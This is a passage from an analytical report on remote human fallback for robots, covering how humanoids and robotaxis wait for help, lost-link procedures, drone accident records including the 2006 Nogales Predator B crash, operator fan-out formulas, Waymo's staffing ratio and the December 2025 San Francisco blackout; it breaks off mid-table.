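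Waiting is more demanding for a humanoid than for a car, which can sit for hours with its parking brake on. A robot holding a 3 kg pan half a metre from its shoulder needs a constant torque of about 15 newton-metres, which heats the motor and drains the battery. If no operator is free for twenty minutes, the robot may have to stop holding the pan up before anyone looks.

The designs makers have described solve only part of this problem. Tau's robot lies down and Embodied AI's AIR stands on wheels, but neither measure deals with an object the robot is holding. 1X avoids the worst case by blocking NEO from cooking at first.

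### A standard in progress

ISO is drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to keep their balance. According to the original proposal, published by BSI, existing standards leave these robots out. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes them. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not cover industrial sites.

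ISO's *Robotics — Part 1* was a working draft in June 2025. A year later, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was a committee draft under review. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. That would mean publication in about mid-2028.

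The standard covers only industrial environments, so it will not settle how a home robot should wait. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version begun in January 2026 that also excludes loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal and acids. For now, makers of home humanoids will have to work out for themselves how a robot holding something like a hot pan should wait for help.

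### When the link drops

Sometimes the robot has to wait because the connection has failed. Robots usually detect this with a heartbeat, a small message that the control desk sends at fixed intervals. If several in a row fail to arrive, the robot's software treats the link as lost.

The number of missed heartbeats a robot allows before stopping is a compromise between needless stops and slow reactions. Suppose the desk sends ten heartbeats a second and the network loses 5% of them at random. A robot that stops after missing three in a row would stop needlessly about four times an hour, and one that stops after five would do so about once in four days of operation. But five missed heartbeats take half a second, and a remotely driven car keeps moving during that time. Real networks also tend to lose messages in bursts, so needless stops would be more common than these estimates.

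The timeout is most urgent in remote takeover, because the robot has lost whoever was controlling its motion. With remote assistance, the robot's software is still in control and could carry on until it needs an answer. Motional nevertheless brings its cars to a safe state when they lose their connection, partly so that it can keep track of the fleet. Nuro's cars do the same after a total loss. (A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in mid-air, so if it loses its link it typically follows a route set in advance.)

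A humanoid can't always stop as soon as the timeout runs out. If it has one foot in the air, it has to finish the step. If it is carrying a pan from the hob to the worktop, it has to go on or turn back to whichever clear surface is closer. Designers could mark the points in each action where the robot can safely pause, and have the software continue to the next one. However, the person may have been in control because the software could not do the task, in which case losing the link leaves the robot without the skill it needs to continue.

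When the connection returns, the robot should discard any commands the outage delayed, as May Mobility's cars do with expired ones. The operator's hands will also have moved. If a hand controller is now 30 cm from where it was and the software copies its position directly, the robot's arm will jump 30 cm. Holding still and sending the operator a fresh picture is safer. Once the operator confirms, the software can follow the controller's movements from the arm's current position.

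### When nobody answers

A remote operator may not reply even when the link is working. As Interiano explained, an Aurora truck would then pull over by itself, so it can stay safe without remote help as long as it finds somewhere to stop.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey doubts that a robot car can always wait safely for help. It argues that a car designed to stop operating until it regains a stable connection depends on timely help, and that the plan assumes the car can get off the road without guidance. The criticism of stopping is weak, because a cautious design should stop when it lacks advice. The doubt about getting off the road is better founded. Waymo prepared its 2 mph creep tool for cars that have stopped in the lane beside a shoulder, and it would not need the tool if its cars could always reach the shoulder alone.

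A car can meet J3016's definition of Level 4, the level that robotaxi companies claim, and still need a person's help to get out of danger. According to the J3016 text in Connected Automated Driving's *dynamic driving task fallback*, a Level 4 system must reach a minimal-risk condition by itself in every situation that requires one. But a stop in the lane can count as a minimal-risk condition, so a car can meet the definition almost anywhere by braking, including in dangerous places.

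Companies could test how safely their robots wait by deliberately interrupting them. On a closed course, testers would cut a vehicle's link or withhold an answer at random moments, sometimes with the shoulder blocked or one sensor feeding in false data. They would record where the vehicle stopped and whether it needed help to reach a safer place. For a humanoid, they would interrupt kitchen tasks done with cold water, count the spills, falls and blows to a child-sized dummy, and time how long the robot could hold its waiting pose. If 300 interruptions caused no harm, the true rate of harm would probably be below 1%, though only for the tasks and rooms tested.

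## What remotely piloted drones show

An aeroplane can't stop while it waits for help, as a car usually can. The US military has flown aircraft by remote control for decades, so drones have the longest record of how well remote control works. The Navy and Marine Corps began using a small drone called the Pioneer in 1985, and the Air Force's much larger Predator first flew in 1994, according to *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, a review by Williams (2004) for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Reaper, also called the Predator B, is a bigger, faster version of the Predator.

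### Two crews for one flight

U.S. Air Forces Central describes a squadron in Southwest Asia whose crews launched Predators using a direct radio link. A crew in the United States then took over by satellite and flew the mission. The local crew took back control to land the aircraft. The direct link reached about 100 nautical miles (185 km), according to an Air Force planning document hosted by FAS.

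The Air Force needed the local crew because of satellite delay. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 km up, so a signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach it and come back down. The picture and the pilot's command each make that trip, so the total delay is nearly half a second, plus any delay from the equipment. An aircraft landing at 100 knots covers about 25 metres in half a second. The delay matters much less high above the ground, where there is nothing nearby to hit.

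Using two crews avoided the delay but added two handovers to every flight. Automatic take-off and landing later let the Air Force do without the local crew. In December 2017, a newer model from the maker, General Atomics, took off and landed itself six times in Arizona while its crew sat about 300 miles away in California (AIN, 2018). The Air Force's operational test pilots first tried automatic take-off and landing in February 2021 (Rio Rosado, 2021, *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test*). By July, according to Air Combat Command, a crew at one Nevada base could use a satellite link to make a Reaper taxi and take off from another base 56 miles away.

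The satellite delay remains with automatic landing, but the aircraft makes the fast corrections itself, as a car does when it follows waypoints from a remote operator. The aircraft still needs a crew "to ensure safety of flight", a spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. The Air Force also had a military reason for the change, which lets it keep crews away from exposed airfields.

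### What the accident counts measure

Williams looked at five military drones separately, because their controls were too different to combine.

| Aircraft | Who lands it | Accidents | Involving human factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | A pilot standing outside, watching it | 32 | 15 (47%) |
| Pioneer | A pilot standing outside, watching it | 239 | 68 (28%) |
| Shadow | An automated landing system | 24 | 5 (21%) |
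| Predator | A pilot at a console, using a forward camera | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Global Hawk | Software following a stored plan | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The pilots standing outside had trouble partly because left and right are reversed when an aircraft flies towards the person steering it. Landing or take-off errors accounted for 10 of the Hunter's 15 human-factors accidents and 53 of the Pioneer's 68. The Shadow had no outside pilot, but its automated landing system failed in six of its 24 accidents. These counts don't show whether the automated system was safer than a pilot, because they don't include how many landings each made.

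Losses per flight hour give a better comparison. Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008) put Predator losses at 14.2 per 100,000 flight hours over the five years to 2005, compared with 3.0 for the crewed U-2 spy plane and 1.6 for the A-10 attack aircraft. Some of that gap is unrelated to remote control. Williams notes that saving money was a higher priority for drones than for crewed aircraft, which left drones with less reliable parts and fewer backup systems.

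The safety record improved as the fleet matured. Blackwell's summary of *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (2013), a master's thesis, gives lifetime rates of 7.58 mishaps per 100,000 hours for the Predator and 4.58 for the Reaper. These rates include aircraft that were damaged but not lost, so the Predator's loss rate must have been much lower outside the five years that Tvaryanas and Thompson studied.

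As the rate fell, the causes seemed to change. An Air Force study reported by FlightGlobal attributed 12 of 15 Predator mishaps from 1997 to 2003 to mechanical failure, but 12 of 15 from 2004 to 2006 to human factors. The human share can rise even if pilots make no more errors per hour. For example, if mechanical failures fall from 12 to 3 per 100,000 hours while human errors stay at 3, the human share rises from 20% to 50%. But for it to reach the 80% found for 2004 to 2006, mechanical failures would have to fall to 0.75, so pilots may also have made more errors per hour.

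The share of accidents attributed to human factors also depends on how the analyst classifies causes. Williams found human factors in two-thirds of the Predator's accidents between late 1999 and 2003, years in which the Air Force study attributed most accidents to machinery. He allowed an accident to count under several causes, and his human factors category included cases where a part failed and the display did not make this clear to the crew. Robot makers could likewise produce very different figures for "operator error" from the same accidents.

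Many of the faults Williams describes were in the controls. A Predator pilot had to go through four menus to switch off the autopilot, which took about seven seconds on average, and the flight controls didn't work until it was off. A key sequence for the aircraft's lights was almost the same as the one for cutting the engine. One pilot accidentally erased the aircraft's onboard memory in flight.

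Handovers between control stations also caused accidents. After one Shadow crashed, its crew sent a command to stop its engine, but the damaged aircraft never received it. The station was still trying to send the command when the crew took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land, so that aircraft received it and crashed too. In another case, a Predator crew carried out its handover checklist in the wrong order and switched off the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable. The aircraft dived into the ground.

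### The Nogales crash

The best-documented handover failure happened in Arizona on April 25, 2006, when US Customs and Border Protection was using a Predator B to watch the Mexican border. The drone's control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator, but the same lever did different things on each. On the pilot's console, the forward position supplied fuel to the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the camera console, the middle position locked the camera's iris, and operators usually left the lever there.

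The pilot's console froze some time after he began a new turn at the controls at 3 a.m., and he decided to fly from the camera console instead. The checklist required him to match the camera console's levers to his own before switching, with a second pilot in the other seat. He told investigators that he was in a "hurry" and did not match them, according to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007).

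The switch took place at 3:32:57. A second later, the recorded data showed the lever in the stop position, and three seconds after that the console displayed an engine-out warning. The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains that the main display on the camera console did not normally show engine data, and the warning was one of several highlighted on another screen. The station also used the same sound for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had dropped.

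The station lost all data from the aircraft at 3:35:03, just over two minutes after the switch. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the problem. Instead, he and the technician thought the second console had frozen too. They shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure, which called for a climb to 15,000 feet.

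Without engine power, the aircraft could only glide. It had switched off its backup satellite link to save battery power, and it soon sank too low for the direct link to reach it. It hit a desert slope at about 3:50, within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

This handover should have been easy, because the same pilot stayed in control, had been following the flight, and only had to change seats. The transfer failed first, when the new console immediately sent a command that nobody had chosen. The pilot then could not work out what had happened, and the aircraft's fallback relied on a running engine. An operator connecting to a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would face the same risks without having seen what happened in the minutes before.

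The NTSB blamed the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor, who should have been in the room but was in a nearby building. The pilot had 27 hours on the Predator B, and his training had not covered airborne handovers. Most of his drone experience was on the original Predator, whose console had no such lever. The NTSB also listed repeated console freezes as a factor. A log listed 16 since December, including two just before this flight. The technician had tried to fix those two by swapping processor cards between the consoles, which may only have moved the fault to the backup.

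Carrigan, Long, Missy Cummings and colleagues argue in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash* that the NTSB report left out many underlying errors.

The danger was already known. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar aircraft stopped during a switch between consoles on a Coast Guard test, and the crew restarted it in time. Williams described the incident in a report published 16 months before the Nogales crash. A checklist is a weak defence against a known hazard because people are most likely to skip it when they are in a hurry. A design change proposed after the crash would have blocked the transfer whenever the levers were in different positions, protecting even a pilot who forgot to check.

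### What an aircraft does when the link drops

The lost-link procedure is an aircraft's version of waiting safely. On the customs service's Predator B, it ran as follows.

1. The aircraft turned to a preset heading. If it was well below a preset altitude, it climbed at full power for 51 seconds.
2. It flew to a point 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 km) away and continued climbing to that altitude if necessary.
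3. It followed a stored route back towards its base. The FAA's permit required it to hold for 30 minutes at set locations on the way.

The pilot could land the aircraft if the link came back. Otherwise, it would eventually run out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route, because this model could not land by itself. The NTSB asked for a route that ended in a safe place to crash. A drone with automatic landing can avoid such a crash if it can reach a suitable runway.

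Open airspace makes this procedure much easier than it would be on the ground. The Predator B could stay up for more than 30 hours, so engineers had a long time to repair a link. It flew in restricted airspace, where controllers could keep other aircraft out of its way if they knew its route. The aircraft at Nogales was high enough that it took about 17 minutes to come down after losing its engine. A standing humanoid that loses power falls to the floor in about a second, and a robotaxi may have only a few hundred metres of clear road ahead.

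Even so, the procedure sometimes failed. In January 2005, a Predator crew restarted both control stations after a computer fault but never regained the link. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Loss of control caused Predator crash* (2005). Air Combat Command describes another Predator that lost the link carrying data to its crew and did not return to base. Searchers found the wreckage the next day.

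People also have to enter the right settings beforehand. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* lists a drone that ran out of fuel and ditched because its crew had not loaded the lost-link settings correctly or pointed an antenna the right way. At Nogales, the pilot who set up the mission entered a lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet and did not raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. The NTSB found that pilots did not know what path the aircraft would initially take.

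Other people need to know the plan too. After the Nogales aircraft lost engine power, it switched off the transponder that identified it on radar. Controllers expected it to fly its usual lost-link course at 15,000 feet, but it was gliding down through unprotected airspace. The pilot told them he had lost the link but not that the aircraft was descending. A home robot that stops in a doorway creates a smaller version of this problem if the people in the house don't know whether it is about to move.

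### From flying to supervising

Williams observed that crews gave most of these drones commands rather than flying them in the ordinary sense. The Global Hawk was the most automated. Software flew the whole mission, including take-off and landing, while the crew monitored the aircraft and operated its sensors. This removed the difficulty of landing by hand, but a mission plan took three to five weeks to write and check. In one accident, a software bug had put a taxiing speed of 155 knots into the plan without the crew knowing. The aircraft accelerated after landing and ran off the taxi route at a turn, and its nose gear collapsed.

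Delivery drones, such as those of Wing and Zipline, also rely on software to fly the route while a person supervises. The number of drones that a regulator lets each person supervise does not show how many that person could help in an emergency. After the Nogales crash, the NTSB thought one pilot could manage a routine flight of a single Predator B but that an emergency could quickly overload them, and it recommended having a backup pilot readily available. Delivery drones need less from their supervisors in normal flight, but a ratio based on normal flights could still leave a supervisor overloaded in an emergency.

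American rules still restrict this kind of flying. Under the FAA's Part 107 rules, most commercial drones must stay within sight of the pilot or a network of observers unless the operator gets a waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules called Part 108 to make longer flights routine. Drones would have to stay at or below 400 feet and take off from approved sites with controlled access, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.

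The FAA missed the February 1, 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final Part 108 rule. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over which aircraft should give way when a drone and a crewed plane meet at low altitude. The FAA sent its final version to the White House's regulatory review office on July 10 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on December 3, with another deadline that month (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

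Until the rule takes effect, the FAA is approving some flights individually. In November, it authorised a company called Skyways to fly a drone from Louisiana to a Shell platform in the Gulf, according to RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026).

The right-of-way dispute matters for remote fallback because a supervisor watching several drones may not notice a low-flying helicopter in time. So either the drone has to detect the helicopter and move away, or the helicopter's pilot has to avoid the drone.

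### Lessons for robots on the ground

The drone record adds support for keeping fast control on board the robot, especially in homes, because a manufacturer cannot station an operator near every home the way the Air Force stationed pilots near its runways.

The handover failures can also happen with other robots, because they came from the controls and not from flight. Like the lever at Nogales, a hand controller can be out of position at the start of any session, not only after a dropped link. The software should check for this before it transfers control, discard commands meant for another robot, and show the operator what the robot is about to do. Operators need to practice switching consoles during a fault as well as ordinary control.

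Waiting for a lost link to return is safer for a drone than for a robot on a street or in a home. A drone's lost-link route depends on height, fuel and airspace that other people keep clear. A street provides none of these, and a robot in a kitchen may be near a child. Drone accident rates are also a poor guide to how often home robots will hurt someone, because a Predator can crash in a desert without injuring anyone, while a humanoid works within reach of people.

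Research on military drones may not apply even to civilian drones, according to *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), a review of what drone pilots need to know. Makers of ground robots therefore need their own figures. They could start by recording every transfer of control, including successful ones, and measuring how often the robot received a command the operator didn't intend and how long the operator took to notice.

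## How many robots one person can cover

Each Predator drone had its own crew, but companies that run ground robots want one operator to cover many. Engineers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one operator can run at acceptable performance.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* derives fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance drops below a level the user has chosen, for instance because it drifts off course. Interaction time is how long the operator then takes to get it working properly again.

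Each robot therefore takes up this share of the operator's time:

*interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)*

Fan-out is one divided by that share, which simplifies to

*fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1*

If a robot works for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, the fan-out is 600 ÷ 30 + 1, or 21. The extra one is the robot the operator is helping while the other 20 work by themselves.

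Twenty-one robots is an ideal maximum. Helping them for 30 seconds each takes 630 seconds, which is exactly as long as one robot's cycle of work and help. To reach this maximum, the operator could never pause, and no two robots could need help at once.

Fan-out can also rise without more work getting done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. One person can then run more robots, but each gets less done. For a laundry robot, shirts folded per operator hour would be a better measure.

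### Adding the waits

Robots also have to wait for the operator. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this to the formula:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell count the time an operator takes to understand a new scene as part of interaction time. Suppose a robot works alone for 600 seconds, then waits 10 seconds in a queue, and the operator needs 20 seconds to read the scene and 30 seconds to help. The last three times add up to 60 seconds, so the fan-out is 600 ÷ 60 + 1, or 11.

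Even 11 is too many if robots call at random moments. The formula treats the waiting time as a given, but it depends on how many robots share the operator. In a standard queue model, with 50 seconds of operator time per call on average, 11 robots would wait about 80 seconds per call instead of 10. The operator could cover only three robots if the average wait had to stay below 10 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit rather than a prediction.

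Both formulas also assume that the robots are identical. Crandall and Cummings (2007) make the same assumption in their work on human-robot teams, but acknowledge that mixed teams raise further issues. A robot that needs 30 seconds of help after every minute of work takes up a third of an operator's time, as much as seven robots that each need the same help after every 10 minutes. A fleet average would hide this difference. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes an MIT simulation in which one person supervises a mixed team of aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles.

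Operator mistakes further reduce the number of robots one person can cover. If one answer in five fails and the robot has to call again, each problem takes 1.25 calls on average. Overloaded operators are likely to make more mistakes, which add to their load.

### Experiments with several vehicles

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. Participants competed for prizes in groups of eight, because some earlier paid participants had not tried very hard. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured the average number moving.

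| What the robot does at an obstacle | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, low-resolution screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off and tries to continue | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a way round those nearby | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

Better robot software made the most difference to fan-out, but obstacles and speed also affected it. The best robot's fan-out fell from 9.1 to 5.1 when obstacles filled 35% of the maze instead of 22%, so a company that measures fan-out in tidy homes could expect a much lower number in cluttered ones. Tripling the simplest robot's speed reduced its fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, which means that people could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

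Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing it until it got stuck. This overestimated neglect time, because people stepped in before the robot got stuck if they saw a dead end ahead or did not trust it. Real robots would probably need even more attention, since the simulated ones never crashed or broke down.

Cummings and Mitchell studied how operators spend their time. Twelve people, nine with some piloting experience, each supervised four simulated military drones in two 30-minute sessions. Each person used one of four displays, which ranged from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired weapons automatically unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

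Dealing with a drone's problem took 82 seconds on average, and waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds. The longest type of delay averaged 264 seconds and occurred when an idle operator had not realised that a drone needed attention. Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones one operator could handle in the busier session by 36% with the most automated display and by as much as 67% with another.

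One display warned people about busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. People who used it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of drones that needed immediate help. But only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are uncertain. Everyone also had four drones, so the experiment could not show the number at which performance collapses.

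Cummings and Mitchell cite other simulations in which one person could control one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, depending on how autonomous the vehicles were. They also cite several studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping operators within that limit would reduce the ideal fan-out from 21 to 14.

The longest delay in the drone experiment should be much shorter when robots call for help, because the operator then knows where to look. If a robot fails without calling, the long delay returns. The two experiments are also around two decades old, so they are better evidence of what limits an operator than of how many of today's robots one person can cover.

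### Why a shared pool beats fixed groups

A company can give each operator a fixed group of robots or send every call to whoever is free. Suppose an operator with a fixed group is busy 70% of the time, with calls that take 30 seconds on average. The simplest queue model gives

*average wait = (busy share ÷ free share) × average call = (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × 30 = 70 seconds*

Some waits are much longer than the average. About three calls in ten get an immediate answer, but one in nine waits more than three minutes. If the operator is busy 90% of the time, the average wait rises to 270 seconds.

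The next table uses the same model for shared pools. Each operator is still busy 70% of the time with 30-second calls.

| Operators in the pool | Calls that have to wait | Average wait over all calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70 s |
| 2 | 58% | 29 s |
| 5 | 38% | 7.6 s |
| 10 | 22% | 2.2 s |
| 20 | 9% | 0.5 s |
| 70 | 0.3% | Less than 0.01 s |

A robot in a fixed group has to wait for its own operator even if another is idle, whereas a robot served by a pool waits only when every operator is busy. In a pool of 70 operators, 21 are free on average, and a chance cluster of calls rarely occupies all 21.

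The model assumes that one robot's call does not make another's more likely, which is false when a blackout stops many robots at once. It also assumes that any operator can take any call, but Waymo matches each request to an agent certified for that type. Splitting 70 operators into seven groups of ten would still leave an average wait of only 2.2 seconds. Waits could be longer for home robots, because a household may allow only a few people to see inside. If a household allowed only two operators and each was busy 70% of the time, the average wait would be 29 seconds.

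A company with too few operators can still answer its robots quickly, but the operators will be overloaded. Seventy operators could be busy 95% of the time and still keep the average wait to about five seconds. In the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite, people's performance fell once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

Zoox monitors how busy its operators are in real time across its centres, according to its letter to Senator Markey. It adds staff when needed, and can also move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Taking cars out of service reduces future calls, but cars already on the road may still need help.

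### Waymo's 43 cars per agent

In February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Futurism put the ratio at roughly 41. The 70 agents include the team that deals with collisions and emergency responders. Waymo called its operator-to-vehicle ratios confidential in its letter to Markey, so 43 is only an overall average and may not match its staffing in any particular city or shift.

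The figure also includes parked cars. Waymo's fleet drove over four million miles a week. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, about 1,600 cars would be on the road at a time, or 23 per agent.

These numbers are strong evidence that people aren't secretly driving the cars. If all 70 agents were working at once and each handled one car, they could attend to only about 4% of those 1,600 cars. Human Progress reaches a similar conclusion and contrasts Waymo with China, where regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles. But the Chinese rule, which regulators have since loosened, reflected worries about safety and taxi drivers' jobs, so it is weak evidence of how often Chinese cars needed help.

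Waymo's ratio doesn't show how often its cars need help either. The table gives three hypothetical workloads, all consistent with 70 agents covering four million miles and 400,000 rides a week.

| Agents' time spent on requests | Average time per request | Requests handled |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 seconds | 2.5 per ride, or one every 4 miles |
| 10% | 30 seconds | One every 3 rides, or every 28 miles |
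| 10% | 2 minutes | One every 11 rides, or every 113 miles |

The request rate in the first row is 28 times the rate in the last, but the number of cars per agent is the same. An outsider would need Waymo's request rate and handling time to tell these cases apart, and its waiting times to know whether 70 agents were enough. The longest 1% of waits would be more informative than the average. Waymo would also have to compare the share of wrong answers at quiet and busy times.

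Waymo has some of this information, because its letter says it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing. The letter also says that requests per mile have fallen. If the robots in the earlier example needed help half as often, their neglect time would double to 20 minutes and the formula would give a fan-out of 21 instead of 11. But if the remaining problems were harder and took twice as long in total, the fan-out would return to 11.

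Waymo says its software resolves most requests before an agent answers, but that share depends partly on staffing. A car that waits longer has more time to resolve the question itself, so slower answers from agents could make the software look more independent.

Waymo's fleet has grown since February. Its June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas with its driverless service in September, up from six cities in February. Herger notes that Waymo does not disclose exact fleet sizes. If Waymo still had 70 agents, each would cover about 55 of the 3,871 vehicles, but it may have added agents too. None of the other six companies gave Markey a ratio, although he had asked for their policies on it. May Mobility wrote only that it employs "a relatively small number" of agents.

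### What the formula implies for home robots

Figure's humanoids failed to complete 44% of their household trials. Suppose each chore takes 10 minutes and an operator needs three minutes to finish a failed one. A robot would then work for about 23 minutes between calls, so one operator could cover eight robots, or six if the operator must stay below 70% busy. If the robots completed 90% of their chores, each would work for 100 minutes between calls, and one operator could cover 24 with the same 70% limit. These are upper limits because they leave out waiting and assume the robot detects every failure.

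When a correction is short, the operator may spend most of the time understanding the scene. Weave's specialists take 5 to 10 seconds to make an adjustment. If a robot needed 10 seconds of help after every 10 minutes of work, the formula would give a fan-out of 61. Adding 20 seconds for the operator to look around an unfamiliar laundry room would cut that to 21. Such a company would gain more from helping operators understand the scene quickly than from helping them move the robot's arms faster.

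Neither calculation applies to a company like Tau, whose operators direct or watch a robot the whole time it is working. The robot has no neglect time, so its fan-out is one even when nothing goes wrong. Before the company can assign each operator more robots, it has to trust the robots to call an operator when they fail.

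## Whether remote fallback keeps its meaning as fleets grow

One operator for every 43 cars may be a real safeguard, but if a fleet keeps growing and its staff doesn't, at some point the operators will have too many cars to be an effective safeguard. Researchers have tried to define what makes human control real. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that a system must respond to people's moral reasons and the relevant facts around it, and that its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an individual overseer needs power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that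 suit the job.

These accounts suggest that a robot's remote operator needs four things: information about the scene, time to use it, power to change what the robot does, and a real chance to refuse. The pilot in the Nogales crash had the power to restart his engine but didn't know it had stopped. When a humanoid is falling, its operator has no time to act. An operator has no real chance to refuse if refusing leads to so many missed targets or stranded robots that almost no one does it.

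Growth puts most pressure on time, especially under correlated demand, when many robots need help at once from a shared cause.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. A lawyer for Waymo told a state hearing that the company had built in a bias towards asking, out of caution during its early deployment, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026).

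The times below come from Waymo's filing (2026) to the same commission and from text messages between the city's mayor and Waymo's co-chief executive, reported in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Some signals are dark, but the cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power |
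| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor reports a Waymo blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and starts parking its cars or calling them back |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations he reported are clear |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That is an average of about two stops per car, though several accounts misreported the total as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo also says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

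People had to retrieve the rest, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counted at least 63 retrievals in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing. It also reported that at least three Waymos got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The number of stops is a poor measure of how long the cars blocked the road, because a two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop each count once. Waymo declined to tell the city supervisors how long the stops lasted. At the state hearing in January, it had claimed that even the number of stops was confidential, but it published that number three weeks later.

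The city also had trouble reaching Waymo by phone. Its emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. In total, they spent nearly three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo's summary of a Fast Company investigation. The hotline mattered because firefighters can ask Waymo to move a stalled car remotely. A state law now requires companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

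### Overload or a dead network

In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days after the blackout, Waymo blames a "concentrated spike" in requests that created a backlog. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* instead says the outage took down 5G service and cut the cars off from their base. The report quotes Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, who blames regulators for requiring the cars to have a 5G connection.

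Waymo's explanation fits the other evidence better. A backlog can form only if requests get through, and the company's later changes are mostly meant to reduce the number of requests. Patchy coverage may still have made things worse on some streets, and ruling that out would require Waymo's connection logs.

Other problems may have lengthened the delays. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, writes that companies in this industry often handle a surplus of requests badly, which can make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. He also saw pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may tell a car to go while the Waymo in front of it is still waiting for an answer. Smith presents this as speculation, since he had no inside knowledge of Waymo's queue.

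Koopman calls the surge an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The timeline gives this some support. The cars coped for about five hours, and after requests rose sharply, Waymo took almost an hour to suspend the service. Waymo said at the city hearing that it had not stopped sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

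### How a surge becomes a standstill

Some invented numbers show how quickly a queue can form. Suppose 800 robots are in a blackout, and each drives for one minute before it has to ask for help again. Seventy operators each take 30 seconds per answer, so together they give 140 answers a minute. To answer all 800 robots once, they need

*800 × 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 343 seconds*

Each robot therefore gets an answer about every 5.7 minutes. It drives for one of those minutes, spends half a minute with an operator and waits in the queue for the other 4.2. At any moment about 140 robots are driving and 590 are waiting for an operator.

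The next table keeps the same robots and operators but changes how long a robot drives between requests.

| Driving time between requests | Average wait for an operator | Share of time spent driving |
|---|---|---|
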